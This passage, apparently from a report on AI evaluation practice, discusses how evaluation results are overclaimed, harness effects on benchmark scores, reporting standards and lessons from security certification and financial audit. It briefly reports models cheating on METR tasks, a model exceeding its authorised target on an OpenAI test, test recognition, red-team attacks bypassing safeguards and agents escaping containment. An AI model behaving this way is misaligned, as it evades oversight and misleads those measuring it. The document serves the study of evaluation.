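It is also invalid to infer a failure rate from failures found by adversarial search. If a red team (people hired to attack a system) breaks a safeguard in 30 of 100 attempts, this doesn't show that the safeguard fails 30% of the time in ordinary use, because the team chose attempts that were likely to work. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) put this as "discovery is not prevalence" in *The Illusion of Evaluation*. Estimating prevalence requires a defined population of users, a way of sampling from it, and an estimate of how often those users meet the relevant situation.

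When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, for example, its experts found a single attack pattern that drew prohibited answers across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. The narrower claim, "Experts found a method that bypasses this safeguard", is enough to justify a repair. Palia and colleagues point out that one verified case of usable help with a chemical weapon may justify restricting access even if nobody knows how often this happens. A statement that a result does not show prevalence therefore shouldn't play down the finding.

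Finally, reports often present a result for a model as a result for a product. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A product's safeguards might block many of Sol's actions, while a product with access to email and company files might give Astra opportunities to misbehave that the test didn't. A narrower statement of Sol's result would be "Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time on this test's difficult or impossible tasks, when run without production safeguards."

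Products also create risks that a test of the model alone can't reveal. Palia and colleagues give the example of a security assistant that accurately summarises the scans it ran but never scanned some critical machines. When a customer-service agent says it issued a refund, they distinguish between that statement, the tool's response, the change in the accounts, and proof that the customer was entitled to the money, since evidence of one doesn't establish the next.

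### OpenAI's playbook and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators starts from the claim and works back to the harness:

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a type of task when the evaluator draws out its best performance | The strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use | The tools, budget, cost and time, and why the setup is realistic |
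| One system outperforms another | A shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup, costs and known limitations |
| A system's safeguards withstand a certain attack | A setup designed to produce the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness and the budget |

Evidence for one of these claims usually doesn't support the others. A shared harness may leave out features that one model needs, so a fair comparison can understate what that model can do. If each model has its own optimised harness, the evaluator has compared whole systems and should label the result that way. In a safeguard test, a weak attack supports only a narrow claim about simple prompting, while an attack with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

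The playbook doesn't cover claims about a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives people. OpenAI says more work is needed on how the harness affects those. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding product. Using Codex may raise OpenAI's scores on ordinary benchmarks, but higher scores on tests of dangerous capabilities would make its models look riskier.

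ARC-AGI-3 illustrates the difference between the first two claims. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games that a model must learn to play without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model:

- *62.7%* with the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own notes.
- *99.9%* with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

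In the playbook's terms, the 62.7% score belongs to a controlled comparison and the 99.9% score to a test of best performance. The two scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels, and the 62.7% came from the maximum level while the 99.9% came from the third-highest. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at the maximum level and 96.7% with reasoning set to "none".

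According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%.

OpenAI knew how much these settings mattered, because five weeks earlier it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. If they also tripled Sol's 7.8%, the comparison under the adapter would be roughly 23% against 99.9%, but this is only a guess because OpenAI's harness may differ from ARC Prize's adapter. Astra's lead is very large either way, but some of the gains attributed to the new model in the mixed comparison came from the harness.

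OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%. That is accurate for the adapter, which uses features available to any developer. ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals that don't represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize had already said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it wouldn't prove AGI. It is good practice to state what a result won't show before the results are in, because nobody can then dismiss the statement as a reaction to an unwelcome score.

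### Results that leave the question open

METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon and considers none of them robust. The estimates differ in how they treat attempts in which the model cheated, and each treatment implies an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating.

| Cheated attempts | Estimate | 95% interval | Implied assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
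| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done about as well as the remaining attempts predict |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | The model would have succeeded |

The middle number's interval extends to more than five years of full-time work, so it is a less sensible compromise than it may look. Discarding the cheated attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

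Despite the failed measurement, METR doesn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It bases this conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because METR names this evidence, readers can judge the conclusion separately from the measurement. The evidence also has weaknesses, since OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and a trend can't rule out a model that departs from it.

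In the same report, METR tells readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. Without the warning, readers might naturally assume that METR was checking OpenAI on the public's behalf, but METR had no guaranteed right to publish.

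Yang and colleagues end their leaderboard audit by saying that their results don't establish that the models trained on the benchmark tasks, that exposure to the tasks improved performance, or that it inflated scores. They also warn against reading an interval that includes zero as evidence of no effect. Neither critics nor developers can therefore cite the audit as proof that the benchmark is contaminated or clean.

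In their audit, Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In 35 of the searches, the top ten results included a page linked to the task. The solution was directly reachable in 7 searches and partly reachable in 23. They state that these numbers describe one search service on one date and don't show that any tested agent retrieved a solution.

### One configuration, one claim, one decision

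Palia and colleagues at Microsoft propose a more structured way to set such boundaries. Their Transparency and Decision-Relevance Record links one version of a product to one claim and one decision. The team starts with the decision, works out exactly which claim would justify it, and then designs the test. Reviewers classify the evidence as supporting, partially supporting, not supporting, contradicting or indeterminate. "Not assessed" and "withheld" are valid entries, but anything withheld needs a reason.

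Every record ends with a formula. For configuration C, the evidence E has one of the five relationships to claim K under conditions A. Then comes the non-claim, "The evidence does not establish U." Because decision D needs K and depends on the uncertainty U, the team recommends action R, with restrictions, monitoring and triggers T for a new test. Here is an invented example:

> Tests on 400 simulated refund requests partially support the claim that version 12 of the support agent refunds only eligible customers. They support it only for honest customers and do not establish how the agent treats customers who lie about their orders. Releasing the agent to everyone requires the claim to hold for those customers too. We recommend letting it issue refunds of up to $50 and send larger requests to staff, with weekly checks of the accounts and a new test whenever its tools or the refund policy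 change.

The formula uses U twice, as the thing the evidence doesn't establish and as an uncertainty the decision depends on. This filters out unknowns that couldn't affect the decision, which don't belong in the summary. It works best for a company deciding about its own product. A benchmark publisher has thousands of readers making different decisions, and can only guess which unknowns matter to them.

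Palia and colleagues say that documentation can't make an unsuitable test valid. If a scorer rewards every completed refund without checking who owns the account, its results don't show whether the refunds were authorised, however carefully the team describes the scorer. The team has to redesign the test or narrow the claim. Their own proposal draws on professional experience and twelve illustrative products, not a systematic study. They say it should remain a proposal until studies show that it improves claims, tests or decisions.

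### Boilerplate, blame and unread warnings

A common objection is that non-claims turn into boilerplate. Vague warnings appeal to authors because they take little thought and can't turn out to be incomplete. Palia and colleagues worry that their record could become "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for filling it in. A sentence is too general if an evaluator could paste it into an unrelated report and it would still be true. "Benchmarks may not reflect real-world performance" fails this test, while the sentence about bugs that the task text already describes passes.

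Stating what a result does not show can also protect authors from blame for a misleading headline. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes this kind of complaint about METR's original paper, which rated its tasks for messiness and disclosed that no model succeeded on more than 30% of attempts at the messier half. The article argues that this should have been the main result, because messier tasks are closer to real work, and that the benchmark would then have had much less impact.

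METR has a reasonable defence, since its main claim is about the rate of improvement, and models can improve quickly on messy tasks while still failing most of them. But many readers took the chart as a guide to what AI can do now, so the critic has a point about presentation. If a headline encourages an inference that the author disclaims elsewhere, the author should change the headline.

The most serious objection to stating limits is that readers don't act on them. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) tested this with 300 clinicians in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*. Each clinician read one abstract, with or without a short limitations section, and rated their confidence in the results from 0 to 10. The average was 4.4 with the section and 4.6 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 0.7-point drop in confidence to a 0.4-point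 rise, so the section probably lowered confidence only slightly, if at all.

This is discouraging, but the trial tested limitations sections rather than non-claims. A typical section mentioned small samples or a lack of blinding and left readers to work out the implications. The participants were also experienced researchers who had little confidence in the abstracts to begin with, so they may already have allowed for such problems.

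Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested a statement much closer to a non-claim. They randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine UK press offices to different suggested edits, one of which added a statement such as "this was an observational study, which does not allow us to conclude" that wine caused the cancer. Such statements appeared in 15% of news stories in the groups assigned this edit and 10% in the others, a difference that was not significant. The comparison was weak because press offices rejected some of the suggestions and added similar statements to other releases themselves. Grouped by what the published press release said, 20% of news stories included such a statement when the release had one, and 0% did when it had none. This second comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that journalists rarely add a non-claim themselves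 and sometimes repeat one they are given.

Adams and colleagues found no evidence that publishers lose attention by including warnings, as they may fear. An earlier observational study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found that 63% of press releases with a caveat about causation received coverage, compared with 47% of those without. All of this research is about health, and readers of AI evaluations may behave differently.

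AI coverage has been mixed. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), published the day Astra launched, gave both scores with their harnesses. eWEEK explained how METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the treatment of cheating. Short labels may be more likely to lose their qualifications. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) discusses OpenAI's "Medium" rating for GPT-4o's persuasion risk. The model's text had only "marginally" crossed the threshold, and its voice had stayed in the low category. Samadi suggests that readers will remember "Medium" more easily than these details, but doesn't test this.

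An evaluator can reduce the problem by putting the condition in the headline, as in "62.7% with the standard harness". In the trial by Adams and colleagues, suggesting that press offices match their headlines and main claims to the evidence raised the share of accurate news headlines from 52% to 56%, a small but significant effect. It came mainly from press releases assigned both this edit and an explicit statement about causation.

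## Reporting standards and what published reports contain

A headline has room for one condition, such as the harness, but a result depends on dozens. If evaluators decide for themselves which conditions to print, readers can't tell whether a missing one was irrelevant or inconvenient. Four recent texts list what a report should contain, and all four are voluntary:

- *NIST AI 800-2* is the draft guide to automated benchmarks that NIST opened for comment in January 2026. Its nine practices cover choosing what to measure, running the test and reporting the results. In July, the International Network was still citing the draft, and a final version doesn't seem to have followed.
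- *The Network's best-practice document* builds on NIST's draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote it for outside evaluators who run tests that somebody else designed.
- *STREAM* is a checklist of 28 criteria for company reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.
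- *Evaluation Cards* is an online tool that combines published scores with information about each benchmark and shows readers what is missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, based it on a review of 52 papers and a small set of interviews.

The table compares the reporting standards on the three documents that a pipeline audit should produce. "Requires" means that a report loses credit if it omits the item.

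| Text | Threat table | Record of accepted risks | Limitations document |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Recommends checks for some threats, such as contamination | No practice on it | Recommends qualified claims |
| International Network | Recommends recording problems found and mitigations applied | Omits | Recommends listing known limitations alongside the code |
| STREAM | Omits | Omits, but requires two facts about the decision | Requires parts, such as the results that would have changed the conclusion |
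| Evaluation Cards | Recommends reporting on contamination and gaming | Omits | Recommends listing known limitations and intended uses |

The texts in the first two rows are not independent. NIST (2026) reports that CAISI hosted the Network's members in December 2025 and that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Agreement between the two texts is therefore weak evidence that evaluators in general agree.

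Under STREAM's first criterion, a report should describe the "threat model", meaning the misuse scenario, such as a novice trying to make a pathogen. This differs from a threat table, which lists ways the test might give the wrong answer. A company could describe the misuse scenario fully without naming any of these.

The Network comes closer by asking evaluators to document each problem they find, decide whether to rerun the affected part and record any mitigation. This produces a log of observed faults, whereas a threat table also lists faults that nobody has seen yet. The Network does warn about several of these, including models that take shortcuts, models that recognise a test, and hosts that serve a degraded version of a model. To catch a degraded model, it suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This should expose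 a broken host, but it introduces a bias because errors that move the evaluator's score towards the developer's are not investigated.

Following the Network's advice can also create a residual risk. It recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks and report results only on the remaining 20–30%, to avoid tuning the setup to the tasks they report. For Model M's 200 security repair tasks, that leaves 40 to 60 for the published score, which roughly doubles the margin of error. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator could reasonably accept the wider margin, or keep more tasks for the final score and tolerate some overfitting. Either way the evaluator accepts a risk, but the document doesn't recommend recording the choice or the reason for it. It also doesn't set priorities for evaluators with little money, and many of its readers will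 have to skip some practices.

STREAM comes closest to a record of acceptance. It calls for companies to report how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deploying the model, and whether there was notable disagreement about what the results meant. This information would help a reader judge how careful the decision was, but would not show who made it. The EU Code calls for more on this point, but signatories send that information to the AI Office.

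STREAM has the most demanding criteria of the four for reporting limits. It calls for companies to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would have led them to a different conclusion. The Network places known limitations in the documentation of the evaluation code, where few buyers will look. Evaluation Cards has a summary view for readers without technical training, which automatically turns a blank field into a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented," even if the evaluator would rather leave it out.

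When details could help an attacker, STREAM sensibly has the company give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues also state their standard's main limit, which is that it rates the reporting and not the evaluation. A useless test could earn full marks if the company described it thoroughly.

### Comments on the NIST draft

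NIST said it didn't plan to publish the feedback on its draft, so the known comments are those that commenters posted themselves, and these may not be typical of the feedback as a whole.

The most substantial comment came from researchers at Princeton, who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft concentrates on what models can do and neglects how reliably they do it. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both score 70% on average, but over five runs the first agent solves 70 tasks every time, while the second solves only about 17 tasks in all five. A company could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it fails, but it couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail.

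The researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also ask evaluators to rephrase prompts, introduce faults such as timeouts, and compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. In their data, accuracy rose steadily among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

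If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident as well as mistaken. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, nearly every agent got better at predicting its own success. An evaluator who finds faulty answer keys should therefore recheck any published claims about confidence, even if the average score barely changed.

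The draft already describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University would require it before anyone makes safety claims about agents, since an agent can break a rule and still reach the right final state. This is a good argument for letting someone outside the company read the transcripts, but a weaker one for publishing them all, because transcripts of cyber tests pose a security risk.

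Eighteen civil-rights and civil-society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), made a different complaint in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which describes a test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. The alliance concluded that evaluators make the most consequential choices at the start, when they decide what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation can miss discrimination if nobody included it in the objectives. The alliance asks NIST to require tests for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes in areas such as housing, lending and employment. NIST's practices are voluntary, so even the final guidance could only recommend these tests.

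Two risks from NFHA's experience also belong in a threat table. Its pipeline relied on a judge model that the provider could withdraw at any time, which would have stopped the evaluation. Its automated scoring also missed invented content and faulty prompt templates, which staff found only by reading the raw data. NFHA also asks NIST to say what an organisation should do when a test finds harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose. The nine practices end with reporting, so an evaluator could follow all of them and still have no procedure for deciding whether to proceed.

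In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, a small group that promotes safety credentials for AI agents, objects that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event and doesn't discuss how often to repeat it or what should trigger a new one. The group also points out that insurers and regulators read these results, and that many of them won't understand a confidence interval. The gap in the draft is real, although the group would benefit from a larger role for credentials.

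NIST has since opened other drafts for comment. One, open until September 16, 2026, contains templates for public AI documentation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). It covers models and datasets but leaves out most of an evaluation pipeline. Another, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

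### What three company reports left out in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had helped write the standard. For most tests, two of them judged each criterion separately, then all three settled the differences and invited the companies to object.

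Their tally covers 23 criteria. At least one report partly met 16 of them, and at least one fully met eight. No single report came close to that combined standard:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

The denominators differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. For example, a report can't describe its human graders if a program did the grading.

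None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving an example question, a full account of how the company drew out the model's best performance, and the conditions under which it would have reached a different conclusion. The first two are fairly easy to fix, since a company can black out a pathogen's name or show the details to an outside body. The third is harder because companies weigh many kinds of evidence together. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a non-binding, indicative set of results that would signal higher risk.

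Two of their cases show how an omission can change a reader's conclusion. In one, the Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model. Beating experts at multiple-choice questions doesn't show that a model can help somebody build a weapon, but it does mean that these six scores can't rule out the danger, which readers couldn't tell from the original chart.

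OpenAI's o3 report used an easier version of a virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggests no progress. The test's developer later ran both models on its recommended version, which asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have been unable to detect the improvement. The developer published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it.

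Zach Stein-Perlman judged reports on the same generation of models more harshly in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He mainly objects that the companies report scores and then assert that the model is safe, without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In its four biology tests, o3 did well on one and matched or beat the experts on the other three, but OpenAI didn't say what result would have led it to conclude that the model could give novices that help.

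He also found that Anthropic's Claude 4 report neither repeated nor mentioned a caveat from its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the earlier report, Anthropic said it no longer considered one set of biology tests a valid way to rule out danger, because the scores were too close to the maximum. An auditor can check for such omissions with little effort by comparing the limitations in each report with those in the previous one and asking about every deletion.

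Stein-Perlman's second complaint is that companies test their models badly and so underestimate them. He gives three examples:

- Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with a better setup, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
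- DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research. After it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the figure was about 0.72.

He says that he picked these cases for effect, so they show how large the error can be but not how common it is. The DeepMind case is also a different kind of problem, because only the rule for combining attempts changed.

The complaint about missing explanations is much better supported, and the STREAM comparison backs it up more systematically. Neither the complaint nor the comparison shows that the models were dangerous. AI Lab Watch, for example, accepts that Meta's model lacked dangerous cyber skills, even though Meta's argument for that conclusion failed.

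Some documents from 2026 partly answer him. Anthropic's Risk Report gives the arguments behind its conclusions, and OpenAI asks outside evaluators in its playbook to justify their setup. But these are individual examples, and the STREAM comparison covers only three reports from a few months in 2025. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, and they had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time. Repeating the comparison on this year's reports would show whether that has continued.

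### Missing fields in 101,843 results

The STREAM comparison examined a few reports closely, while Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the total in the paper's abstract; the main text gives 101,955).

Researchers first checked whether published scores came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, this is the temperature and the maximum output length. For agent benchmarks, it also includes the harness and the evaluation plan and limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the required items. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The evaluation plan and limits were missing from all agent benchmark results.

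For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

The second measure was the share of a 28-field record that existed for each benchmark. The median was 10.7%, equivalent to three fields. Nearly every benchmark had a score and a type of score. None had a link to a preregistration, a plan that researchers publish before they collect data, although the International Network's glossary calls preregistration best practice.

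But the 10.7% figure probably exaggerates how little benchmark developers write down. Evaluation Cards takes its benchmark descriptions from automatically generated summaries, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore probably lacks a summary, and some of its missing fields may be in a paper that the software never processed. Some of the missing settings may also be reported elsewhere, since many of the records came from leaderboards, which often leave out such details. A buyer who sees only the leaderboard still won't have them.

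The third measure was how often anybody checked a result. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Reuel and colleagues examined 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric, and the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 (51.9%). Some of those differences will be noise, because the threshold is the same for a benchmark of 50 questions as for one of 5,000. People may also be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result, so the share can't be applied to scores that nobody has repeated. Still, it is high enough that a single unconfirmed score deserves some suspicion.

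Evaluation Cards also breaks a score down to show what it measured. For example, the 0.994 on "MATH" that the company Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-5 is the model's accuracy on one part of a smaller test called MATH-500. Reuel and colleagues give no grades and set no pass mark because they want to make omissions visible and leave the judgment to readers. This avoids the false precision of a single quality score but also puts less pressure on developers to improve.

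### Who publishes all three documents

None of the developers, institutes and benchmark publishers covered so far is known to publish a threat table, a record of accepted risks and a limitations document for the same pipeline, though some organisation may. The Evaluation Cards survey can't establish whether any does, because its fields cover only what is likely to appear in published material. Reuel and colleagues limited the fields deliberately, since people had ignored earlier reporting tools that gave them new forms to fill in. As a result, the survey can't identify a type of record as missing if nobody publishes it.

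The leaderboard audit by Yang and colleagues is the fullest example among the cases above. It amounts to a threat table and a limitations document, but only for one family of threats. It contains no accepted risks because outside auditors have no authority to accept risks on a leaderboard's behalf. BenchRisk covers a much wider range of failures but records no accepted risks either.

Government bodies have published some of the limits and accepted risks of their evaluations. When NIST announced a programme that tests models on unseen data, it warned people not to read too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. PYMNTS reported the warning before the testing began. The UK AI Security Institute had accepted the risk of giving its agents open internet access, but it published an account of that risk only after the agents had targeted real people.

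An earlier notice might have helped by letting people outside the institute ask whether a judgment about older models still held for newer ones. But publishing such a record in full would have shown attackers which tests were weakly contained. STREAM's arrangement for sensitive details would suit this case. The evaluator could show the full record to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation that a named person had accepted the risk. The confirmation would include which models the acceptance covered and when it ended.

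## Audit practice in security certification, accounting, medicine and defence

Product security certification, financial auditing, medical devices and defence offer models for AI evaluation. These fields have had decades to settle who signs an audit record and how much of it the public sees. For each, it helps to ask what a favourable result means, who accepts the remaining risk, who must disclose what, and what happens when the check is wrong.

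### Common Criteria certificates

The Common Criteria is the main international standard for certifying the security of IT products such as routers and operating systems. A vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory to test its product, a national body reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the certificate. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of how these evaluations fail, reports that they routinely take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

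Every evaluation is based on a security target, a document in which the vendor lists the product's security functions and specifies which parts the laboratory will examine. In the US, the target must also match a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for that type of product. The laboratory follows the vendor's instructions to put the product into its evaluated configuration, then tests it in that configuration.

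A certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target. It doesn't mean that the product is free of vulnerabilities, and it doesn't cover other configurations, later versions or anything outside the boundary of the evaluation, which may include the features that customers use most.

The certificate doesn't record anyone accepting the remaining risk. In practice the buyer takes it on, often without knowing. In a US federal agency, however, an authorising official would have to accept the risk for the whole system. The security target and a certification report are public, but the laboratory's detailed technical report is not. If the laboratory missed something, this mainly harms buyers and the scheme's reputation.

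Laboratories that evaluate products for security certification have missed serious flaws. Researchers found ROCA, a weakness in encryption keys, in chips certified at high assurance levels, which evaluators had judged resistant to highly capable attackers. A certified terminal for entering card PINs was vulnerable to a cheap physical attack that nobody had thought to test for.

Patel sorts the ways an evaluation can go wrong into nine classes. The last column, which is not part of Patel's study, gives the nearest equivalent in AI evaluation for each class.

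| Class | What goes wrong | Nearest equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary is too wide to document, or omits what customers use | A company uses a test of the model alone to support a claim about a product |
| Conformance | The product lacks something the protection profile requires | A company commits to a reporting standard that its evaluation can't meet |
| Requirements | The documents list twelve encryption options and the device offers nine | The report describes a setting that the harness didn't use |
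| Evidence | Nobody can tie the records to the version under test | Transcripts don't identify the harness version |
| Cryptography | The vendor makes exact claims about chips and code it didn't build | An evaluator relies on a supplier's isolation without checking it |
| Test coverage | Testing is thorough where it is easy and thin where it is hard | A benchmark includes only tasks that a program can score |
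| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a search for known weaknesses for a determined attack | Readers take brief red-teaming as proof that a safeguard holds |
| Guidance | The instructions don't lead to the evaluated configuration | The report omits settings that others need to rerun the test |
| Drift | The product or its settings change after certification | The developer updates the model after the evaluation |

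Seven of the nine classes come from decisions that the product team controls, and most of those decisions precede the evaluation. The other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, come from the certification model itself, because a bounded search can't find every flaw and a certificate describes the product at only one moment. Patel makes no claim about how common each class is. The study draws on public records and on one evaluator's work at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

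Patel observes that most security tests check that something doesn't happen, which is harder to prove than success. If a device correctly rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the network record shows a closed connection but not the reason. In a sound test, the evaluator can cause the forbidden event, the device blocks it for the right reason, and the record shows that reason. A test of a containment claim, such as "agents cannot reach the internet", must meet the same three requirements. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model try to escape before the real runs, which covers the first. The partner still has to confirm that the isolation blocked the attempt, since the model might have failed through lack of effort.

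### Financial audit opinions

A financial auditor gives an opinion on accounts that a company's managers prepared. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Under its standard *AS 3101*, a clean or "unqualified" opinion means the auditor has concluded that the accounts as a whole are "presented fairly, in all material respects", in line with the relevant accounting rules.

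Reasonable assurance and materiality limit that claim. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Auditors examine samples of the evidence, so they can miss misstatements. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), materiality depends on the size of a misstatement, how much the item matters to that company, and how many parts of the accounts the misstatement affects.

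Materiality is easy to apply to a test score if the evaluator knows what decision the score will inform. A 3-point error in Model M's score of 60% is material to a buyer whose cut-off is 58%, but not to one whose cut-off is 40%.

When auditors can't give a clean opinion, they have three alternatives, which the international standard *ISA 705 (Revised)* also uses:

- *Qualified opinion*: the accounts are fair except for the effects of a stated problem.
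- *Adverse opinion*: the accounts are not fair.
- *Disclaimer of opinion*: the auditor gives no opinion, usually because there wasn't enough evidence to form one.

The choice often depends on a scope limitation, meaning that the auditor couldn't carry out a check that seemed necessary. The PCAOB's *AI 23* (where "AI" stands for "auditing interpretation") explains that the limitation isn't significant if, for example, timing made the check impossible but another check gives satisfactory evidence. If the client imposed a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

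A narrow task is different from a scope limitation. An accountant may agree to report only on the balance sheet, and can give a clean opinion on it if nobody restricts the evidence behind it. Similarly, an evaluator who agrees to test only cyber skills can report a full result on them. But if the developer withholds the logs of those tests, the evaluator has a scope limitation.

The PCAOB also requires a qualified opinion to include the word "except" or "exception", because "subject to" isn't forceful enough. The exception must concern the possible effect on the accounts, not the restriction on the audit. For Model M, "except for our limited access to the logs" would fail this test, while "except that up to 30 of the 120 passes may have copied a published repair, which would reduce the score to 45%" would pass. The auditor must also describe the scope of the audit and can't leave this to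 a note by the client. In AI, by contrast, readers often learn about an outside evaluation only from the developer's own report.

Auditors distinguish evidence that doesn't exist yet from evidence that somebody withheld or discarded. Nobody can know how a pending lawsuit will end, so an auditor can usually give a clean opinion if the company's estimate has enough support. But a qualified opinion or a disclaimer is appropriate if managers withheld evidence or the company discarded it under its retention policy. A testing supplier's expired network logs count as discarded evidence.

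An auditor who disclaims an opinion must give all the substantive reasons but should not list the checks performed, because a long list would overshadow the disclaimer. The auditor also may not give opinions on individual items. METR came close to a disclaimer when it published three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust. An accountant in that position would have left out the estimates, which the press did repeat. But researchers can learn from how far apart the estimates are, so evaluators would do better to make "no reliable estimate" the headline and keep the numbers in an appendix.

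Investors bear the risk that remains after an audit, and nobody formally accepts it on their behalf. Audit failures can have severe consequences, and the profession's record is mixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes how the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron collapsed. The board's inspections have since repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking, and reforms didn't prevent the scandal at Wirecard, a German payments company. Much of the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of catching deliberate deception.

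### Medical devices and overall residual risk

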